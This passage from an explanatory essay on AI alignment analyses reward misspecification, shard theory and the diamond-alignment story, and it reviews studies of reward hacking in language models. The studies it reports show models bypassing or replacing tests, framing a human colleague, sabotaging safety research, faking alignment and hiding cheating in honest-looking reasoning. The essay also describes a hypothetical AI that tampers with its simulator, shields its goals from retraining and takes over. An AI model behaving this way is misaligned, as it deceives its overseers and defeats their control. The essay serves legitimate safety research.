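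The difficulty seems fixed in the one-dimensional result, since the result applies to every goal that the model allows, however simple. But the result shows that catastrophic values exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say that their spiked example isn't particularly natural and that estimating the likelihood would require assumptions about how training selects values. If training strongly favours simple functions, thin spikes may be rare.

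*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a case without a hidden spike. An agent can reach a valuable goal through a useful intermediate state, but it then returns to an ordinary state for a long time. Suppose each visit to the goal is worth 1,000 and about 1,000 ordinary steps follow, so the agent averages about 1 per step. If the designers mistakenly give a reward of 50 for each step in the intermediate state, the agent does best by staying there and never reaching the goal.

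The mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, and the environment has just a few states, all of which the agent observes correctly. Some of the difficulty of specifying a simple goal therefore comes from the precision that strong optimisation requires, not from false evidence.

### Costs that multiply

The simple model adds the fixed cost to the cost of complexity, but the two may multiply instead. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information designers must supply about what they want before a highly capable agent can safely pursue it. Under their assumptions,

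bits needed ≥ (1/p) × d.

Here p describes the environment. It is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments the agent might face, for the outcome where that average is highest. If p is small, designers can't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they have to say which of a great many outcomes would be acceptable.

The other factor, d, is a KL divergence that describes the goal and grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. Suppose that outcomes worth less than 0.5 on average count as catastrophic, and that an agent pursuing an arbitrary goal would achieve outcomes worth about 0.001. Then d is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the designers must supply at least 4 million bits.

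In this model, most of the difficulty comes from the environment. If an arbitrary goal achieved only 0.000001, a thousand times less, d would rise from about 4 bits to about 9, roughly doubling the total. If p instead fell from one in a million to one in a billion, the total would be 1,000 times larger.

That seems to support a large fixed cost, but the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A goal such as "count the diamonds" breaks this assumption, because one short rule gives the score of every outcome. Designers never have to supply more information than the goal contains, so the bound can't require millions of bits for a goal that takes only a few hundred to state. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, but this doesn't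 cover the diamond goal either. The theorem is therefore about complicated goals, and it shows how an unpredictable environment increases the information designers must supply to specify them.

They also describe a hypothetical coding agent that runs an energy grid and scores well if there are few outages and its code passes simulated tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, and passes the tests by altering the simulator. The first trick exploits an omission, and designers could prevent it by adding the safety limits to the goal. The second is tampering, and a longer description of a good grid would not prevent it if the agent could still alter the simulator.

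Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, counts messages between people and AIs instead. A group of N agents, some of them human, must reach approximate agreement about how well things are going on each of M objectives. Each objective concerns a world with D possible states. The agents start with beliefs that differ by an amount ν and must end with estimates within ε of each other. For a broad class of procedures in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, the number of bits they must exchange in the worst case grows at least in proportion to

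M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)).

Suppose that one person and one AI start with beliefs that differ by 0.1 about a world with a million states, and need to agree to within one-eighth. Leaving out constant factors, the formula gives about 400,000 for one objective and 40 million for 100. The terms for the number of agents, the size of the world, the difference in beliefs and the required accuracy are fixed in the sense that they apply even to a single objective and don't depend on M, the number of objectives. But they multiply M, so each further objective adds about as much to the total as the first.

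Real agents can't reason perfectly, which can make agreement much slower. Nayebi calculates an upper limit of about 10 to the power of 19 trillion basic operations for two agents with one objective and very loose requirements. This limit applies to one procedure, in which the agents must also be hard to distinguish from perfect reasoners, so it doesn't set a fixed minimum for every procedure.

A separate lower bound applies to procedures that learn about another agent's beliefs by random sampling. If two agents disagree only about a one-in-a-billion hazard, they may need about a billion samples to discover it. The theorem supports the conclusion that random checks will miss rare errors, which is narrower than Nayebi's claim that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large worlds. Reward hacking also requires an actor to find an error and benefit from it, and overseers can look where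 hazards are most likely instead of sampling at random, as Nayebi recommends.

These results apply only indirectly to Turner's dispute. A single objective can be complicated, so M doesn't measure goal complexity exactly. The theorems are also about agreement, not truth, so a person and an AI could quickly agree that there is an apricot on the plate when it is actually made of wax.

### Measuring the two costs separately

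The drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how to measure part of the difficulty that doesn't depend on the goal's complexity. They kept the same simple goal and changed what the grader could see. When they trained the simulated robot with a judge that watched recordings, instead of with the simulator's own record, grading errors made the robot get the wrong drawer nine percentage points more often.

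To measure how much a goal's complexity adds to the difficulty, researchers could instead keep the cameras, the robot and the amount of training the same and lengthen the goal. The first goal might be to open the middle drawer, the second to open it without moving a cup, the third to also avoid touching the other drawers, and so on. For each goal, the researchers could count how many labelled examples the grader needed before 95% of the trained robot's high-scoring attempts were real successes.

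If they plotted that number against the number of conditions, the slope would estimate m and the intercept would estimate F. Repeating the experiment with the simulator's record in place of the cameras would show how much of F and m came from poor observation. If Turner is right, the line for the cameras would start high and rise slowly. If it curved upwards, the difficulties would be multiplying or the conditions interacting, and the simple model would be wrong.

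The researchers would have to choose the conditions and the robot carefully. A camera that shows the drawers clearly may not show whether a cup has cracked, so adding "without damaging the cup" would make the goal both longer and harder to observe. A weak robot might never discover the fakes that make a simple goal hard to grade, in which case the experiment would underestimate F for a more capable robot.

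## Can an AI learn the intended goal from an imperfect grader?

The experiment with lengthening goals would measure how difficult it is to build a grader that still works when a capable actor searches hard for ways to fool it. Turner thinks this is difficult for any real-world goal and concludes that designers should stop trying. On his view, an AI can come to care about diamonds through training on imperfect rewards, so nobody needs such a grader.

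### Wanting diamonds or wanting a high grade

Suppose designers build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, then succeed in training an actor whose only goal is a high score from the grader. If the best honest plan scores 1,000,000 and a plan that exploits an error in the grader scores 1,000,001, the actor prefers the second. The designers have solved inner alignment, since the actor has the goal they trained it to have, but that goal leads the capable actor to search for the grader's mistakes.

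The actor can do this without tampering with the grader. Turner imagines grading each plan by how highly Albert Einstein would have rated it after thinking for a while. Einstein is dead, so the actor can't influence him, but it would still look for a plan that would have misled him. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. Turner would therefore abandon every scheme in which an actor aims for a grader's approval, including one where the grader is an honest reporter and the actor aims for a "yes" about the diamond in the vault.

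Turner introduces his alternative with the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about what she would judge to be hard work, or about working hard. In the first case, he gains as much from fooling her as from studying. In the second, he hears his friends discussing a video game before class, predicts that he will daydream through mathematics if he stays, and makes an excuse to leave. He compares a couple of plans by how much he would learn, so he has no reason to choose one that would only look good to his mother.

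The second boy might still fool himself, since he judges plans by his own idea of hard work. Turner replies that the boy has no reason to try. Someone who values time with friends rejects a trick for feeling as if they had company, because they can predict that it would leave them daydreaming alone. Similarly, the gridworld agent that judged futures by its present reward function had no direct reason to flip the reward switches.

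But an agent can run into errors without looking for them. One critic describes an AI that cares about diamonds and runs fleets of factories, where even a 0.001% gain in efficiency is worth a lot. It finds a cheaper process that adds impurities, and must decide whether the product is still diamond. A long search for cheaper processes will favour those whose product counts as diamond only because the AI's concept is vague. Another critic points out that people talk themselves into strange ideologies, and that an AI that thinks as much as a whole society would have many more chances to do the same.

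Turner accepts that such an agent remains vulnerable, but argues that it will try to avoid these errors while a grade-seeker tries to find them. That difference seems real, but how much it helps depends on how many plans the agent has to compare. As with rare fakes, an agent that compares three plans will seldom meet one that exploits a flaw in its concept of diamond. An agent that compares 100,000 factory designs may well meet one, and must then recognise the flaw to avoid the error.

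### How a reward changes a network

Turner's other claim is about what rewards do. People often speak as if a reward function told the AI its goal. In a standard policy-gradient method, the reward is a number that scales a change to the network:

θ ← θ + α r ∇ log π(a | s).

The agent took action a in situation s and got reward r. As in the decoupled version, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more likely, and α sets the step size. A positive reward strengthens whatever calculations led to the action, and a negative one weakens them. The formula includes the value of r but no information about what r was supposed to measure.

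A tiny network with two concepts, "diamond" and "shiny", shows the effect. Each concept is either active or inactive and has a weight that starts at zero. The network walks towards an object with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the sum of the active concepts' weights. After it does so, each active concept's weight changes by αr(1 − p), where r is the reward and the learning rate α is 1. The weights of inactive concepts stay the same.

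| Event | Probability beforehand | Reward | "Diamond" weight afterwards | "Shiny" weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to a diamond | 50% | +1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Walks to shiny glass | 62% | −1 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Walks to a diamond | 65% | +1 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Walks to shiny glass | 62% | −1 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

After four rewards, the network approaches diamonds mainly because they are diamonds. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, although that isn't the goal.

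The formula also shows that a wrong reward has little effect on training while the agent rarely tries the behaviour that earns it. If staying put earns nothing, the average change to an active weight per encounter is αrp(1 − p). That is 0.25 when the network approaches half the time, but only about 0.001 when it approaches once in 1,000 encounters.

The result depends on which concepts the network has and whether the training situations separate them. Without the glass, both weights would have risen together. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right.

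### A training story for diamonds

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) describes in detail how ordinary training might produce an AI that makes a great many diamonds but doesn't maximise them. Turner uses the term "shard" for an influence on the AI's decisions that is triggered by certain situations, and the example follows the growth of a diamond shard.

| Stage | What happens | What has to go right |
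|---|---|---|
| Learning about the world | The network learns to predict large amounts of data, with extra material on diamonds | It forms a concept of diamond close to the human one |
| Copying people | It imitates people in simulations, some of whom walk to diamonds because they want them | It learns to act on the concept |
| First rewards | Approaching a diamond earns a reward, while approaching a sapphire, some chairs or another shiny white object earns a penalty | The diamond concept gets the credit, while the agent is still too simple to game its training |
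| Harder tasks | It plays chess and solves real mazes, and finds a diamond and a reward at the end of each | The desire for diamonds grows along with its planning ability |
| Gambles | Taking a sure two diamonds earns a penalty, and taking a 50% chance of five earns a reward | It wants more diamonds, not just enough |
| Reflection | It comes to understand its own training and protects its goals from further change | Diamonds still guide most of its decisions |

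By the end, the AI also has shards for power and games, and weaker ones for reward and human approval. These settle into one stable set of goals dominated by diamonds. The AI then takes over the world, killing everyone. Turner allows this because the story is meant only to test whether designers can choose what an AI cares about.

The designers in the story don't have to define diamond or decide whether carbon-14 counts, because the AI steers towards typical diamonds. They also don't need a formula for reconnecting the goal to the AI's concepts when its understanding of physics improves. Each reward strengthens the concept that led the AI to the diamond, which should keep that concept in use as new ones appear. But Turner lists sudden changes in how the AI understands itself as an open problem. For example, an AI that believes it is a robot may discover that it runs on a server farm, and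 it is unclear what its desire to be near diamonds would then mean.

The early rewards matter most, because an AI clever enough to control its own training could ignore later rewards by setting its learning rate to zero. The designers would therefore have to grade a simple robot well enough that it acquires the right goal before it becomes clever, but they would never have to grade the plans of a superintelligent AI.

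### Does the difficulty return in another form?

Critics reply that installing exactly the right goal may be no easier than building a perfect overseer. The mother might end up with a son who values difficult work for its own sake, so he takes ever harder courses and gets ever worse marks. If designers reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks because those thoughts led to diamonds, the AI might later fill the universe with quartz. A wrong goal inside the AI directs all its planning, just as a wrong grade would.

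Turner answers that values don't have to be perfect. A person can love their mother without having an exactly correct definition of loving her, and weakening one of many influences on an agent's decisions might change only some of those decisions. But the critic accepted that imperfect values can be good enough, and argued that imperfect graders can be too, since a grader with errors is safe if the actor can't exploit them. Neither argument shows which kind of imperfection, in values or in graders, designers could keep small enough.

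Another objection is that the rewards must still track diamonds in new situations, such as when the AI has hidden a diamond from the evaluation system. Turner expects occasional mistakes to do little harm, and the update formula partly supports this. Suppose the agent sometimes walks to a photograph of a diamond. The overseer gives +1 if it mistakes the photograph for a real diamond, which happens in a share f of cases, and −1 otherwise, so the average reward is 2f − 1. If f is 10%, the average is −0.8, so the correct grades outweigh the mistakes and the agent learns to avoid photographs. If the overseer has a consistent blind spot and f is 90%, the average is +0.8, and training encourages walking to photographs almost as strongly as walking to diamonds.

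The story avoids this by giving the crucial rewards early, when the robot is simple and anyone can watch it approach an object. Grades then need to be accurate only for situations that occur in that period, rather than for every possible plan. This seems to be the approach's main advantage over robust grading. The approach suits goals with clear examples, but it would help less with a goal such as long-term health, where the overseer can't reliably grade even the early examples.

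For the plan to work, what an agent learns early must also shape what it learns later. A commenter on the story doubted that this would hold in very large networks, where each update makes a smaller change. Such networks may generalise well because they strengthen every explanation that fits the data. In that case, a desire for diamonds and a desire for whatever the overseer rewards might both grow. The commenter thought it too good to be true that the quirks of training would be exactly what designers need. Turner replied that this was no reason for the plan to fail, and that some people form good values through a learning process with similar quirks.

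Soares was more pessimistic in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022), arguing that an agent trained only to reach diamonds would never learn to think. If designers added tasks that required thinking, he thought the rewards would also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world. Turner pointed out that the story already included such tasks. He accepted that the agent would acquire other goals, but saw no reason for them to replace its goal of reaching diamonds.

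They also disagreed about which of the AI's goals would survive reflection. Soares gave the example of a person who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. On reflection, the person may side with the unease. An AI's slight concern for diamonds in certain situations might likewise disappear once the AI resolved its inner conflicts. Turner replied that an AI that decides by counting diamonds would reject any change that led to fewer of them.

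That reply works only if the desire for diamonds controls the decision about how to change. A commenter compared many human desires to the urge to eat ice cream when it is in sight. People don't conclude from the urge that eating ice cream is a fundamental good, and they treat it as something to work around when they plan their lives. The desires most closely tied to planning, such as the desire for power, might have much more influence.

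Even a small loss at each stage could add up. If an AI kept 95% of its original goals through each of 100 rounds of self-improvement, it would end with about 0.6% of them. As Turner expects, an AI that understood this would try to prevent the loss, but it would have to become able to before the loss was large.

### What wrong rewards teach language models

When Turner and Soares had this exchange in 2022, there was little direct evidence about what a capable model learns from wrong rewards. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to game coding tasks. They told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through extra training on invented documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked, taken from Anthropic's training. For example, a program could exit before any test ran,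 or return an object that counted as equal to every correct answer.

The models learned to cheat and then misbehaved in settings unrelated to the tests. They cooperated with malicious actors, tried to sabotage safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call such broad effects of narrow training "emergent misalignment." No reward function had rewarded sabotage, which supports Turner's view that a reward strengthens something in the model rather than simply making the scored quantity its goal. But the result is also evidence against the idea that mistaken rewards teach only small, local faults.

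The study also tested "inoculation prompting", in which the training instructions describe the cheating as acceptable. Models trained this way still cheated, but the broader misbehaviour mostly did not appear. The grader made the same mistakes as before, so the change in wording altered what the models learned from them. This supports Turner's claim that designers can influence an AI's goals without a better grader. However, the method doesn't instil the intended goal, because the models still cheat instead of writing working code.

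Attempts to reproduce these results have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models at the UK's AI Security Institute. In one test, a trading assistant can expand its role by inventing a legal violation and blaming it on a human colleague. A small model that had learned to cheat on code framed the colleague in 65% of trials, and a version trained with a different random seed did so in 39%. On three other tests, the first model misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of cases. Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that their results for inoculation prompting were too noisy to show much.

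They also found that a KL penalty could lead a model to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt. An overseer who read the reasoning would have missed the cheating. Without the penalty, the models wrote openly about the cheat, and broader misbehaviour was more common.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports clearer results with Llama-3.3-70B. It used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so models had to cheat to pass. Models that learned to cheat had misalignment scores of 0.25 to 0.36 (higher is worse) across five runs. With inoculation prompts, the scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

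Jose and Stastny then asked whether they could prepare a model in advance, as Turner's story requires. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in training. The model adopted this view in conversation, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55, worse than models not trained on the documents.

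Another test used documents to link cheating with particular ethical positions, and models that learned to cheat then adopted those positions. So early training can shape what a model learns from later rewards, which supports the basic idea of the diamond story. But the method worked when the link was new and failed when it had to override an existing one, and the model's stated beliefs did not show which would happen. Designers who asked an AI early in its training whether it cared about diamonds might be similarly misled.

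Models that learn to cheat don't always misbehave more broadly. Other researchers trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a more varied set of coding tasks and never told them how to cheat. The models discovered many tricks, including replacing the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. They cheated more on some new tasks but showed almost no other misbehaviour, even when the instructions during training called cheating evil. They seem to have learned a collection of tricks without a general desire for reward. This favours Turner's picture of many local influences and suggests that their effects are hard to predict.

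Correct grades also don't guarantee that an AI learns the intended goal. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) had a model answer under instructions that encouraged gaming, then trained it on those answers with the encouragement removed. Gaming increased even though every outcome label was correct. In a later analysis of the same experiment, half of the reasoning samples mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. Training may have reinforced this reasoning along with the correct answers.

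This is the best evidence for Turner's claim that grading outcomes correctly is not enough. The reverse procedure supports the claim that correct grading may not be necessary either. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) describes having a model answer under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then training it as if the instructions had permitted it. This reduced four kinds of gaming, including overwriting the evaluation function and flattering users, without correcting the rewards. Unlike inoculation prompting, the method was meant to reduce the gaming itself. But someone has to suspect a kind of misbehaviour before they can write instructions about it, so the method would miss a fake that nobody has thought of.

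Some findings favour the critics. Turner expected reward to become at most a weak, secondary goal, because a model would learn about diamonds before it learned about its training. OpenAI found that as capabilities training went on, o3 and later models reasoned more about how a task was graded or monitored, in tests and games as well as ordinary tasks. The concepts needed for a desire for reward are therefore active during training, when rewards can strengthen them. This doesn't show that the models want a grader's approval, since a student may also study the marking scheme in order to learn.

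Good behaviour in tests also does not show that a method has worked. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that a model seems well behaved until a trigger appears in its context.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes, who criticised Silver and Sutton's proposal to base rewards on measured consequences, agrees that a trained agent's goals can differ from its reward function. For example, people avoid addictive drugs that their brains would find rewarding, and some take medicine that makes a drug less rewarding. But Byrnes expects that if an agent keeps learning, it will fit its reward function more and more closely, including the function's errors.

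In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls for research on which reward functions would produce an AI that cares about people. A small change to the reward can greatly change what an AI learns to do. If programmers reverse the sign of the reward for winning a board game, the same learning algorithm becomes very good at losing. Yet a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically devotes a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to maximise it.

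In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls rewards "behaviorist" if they depend only on visible actions and the state of the world, and argues that they will teach a sufficiently capable agent to break rules when nobody can tell. The main example is penalising an AI for lying, which sounds like a good idea. But if the penalty depends on detection, this is the same rule as penalising the AI for getting caught, which sounds like a bad idea.

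Human learning may offer an alternative. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers someone a small treat for their spouse in exchange for destroying a planet of happy aliens, and promises that nobody will ever find out. Most people would refuse, and thinking about the aliens would make them feel bad even though they would never see the harm. Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain has a detector for other people that learns from faces, voices and touch. In his account, the detector stops learning when nobody is present but still responds to thoughts about people, so a person doesn't gradually learn that harming an absent friend is fine just because no unpleasant sight follows.

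An AI version might train a detector to recognize "real apricot" in the actor's internal calculations while a person bites the fruit to check, then stop updating the detector whenever nobody can check. The detector could then no longer learn from a convincing picture that wax counts, and the reward would depend on what the actor believed it was doing. This is close to the belief-based rewards of Everitt and colleagues, and like them it works only if the detector reads the actor's beliefs correctly and the actor keeps encoding them the same way. The actor would also be training against the detector, and in Cundy and Gleave's experiments this sometimes led models to evade detection.

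Byrnes describes a similar trade-off for the agent's desires. If training continues too long, the agent learns to exploit errors in the reward. If it stops too soon, the agent keeps a rough early version of the goal, and the outcome depends on the order in which it learned things and how it extends its concepts to new cases. Turner's AI protects its love of diamonds from further training to avoid the first problem, but this exposes it to the second. Byrnes thinks that stopping all updates to the agent's desires at a fixed time is too crude, and suggests blocking only certain kinds of update in certain situations, but has no complete solution.

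The comparison with the brain is also contested. Byrnes accepts that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning, partly because they define the term differently. One commenter thought the questions also applied to language models, since developers already train them on scores from another model, which interprets a long written description of good behaviour. The commenter saw plenty of work on how existing training affects models, but little that compared the results of different reward functions.
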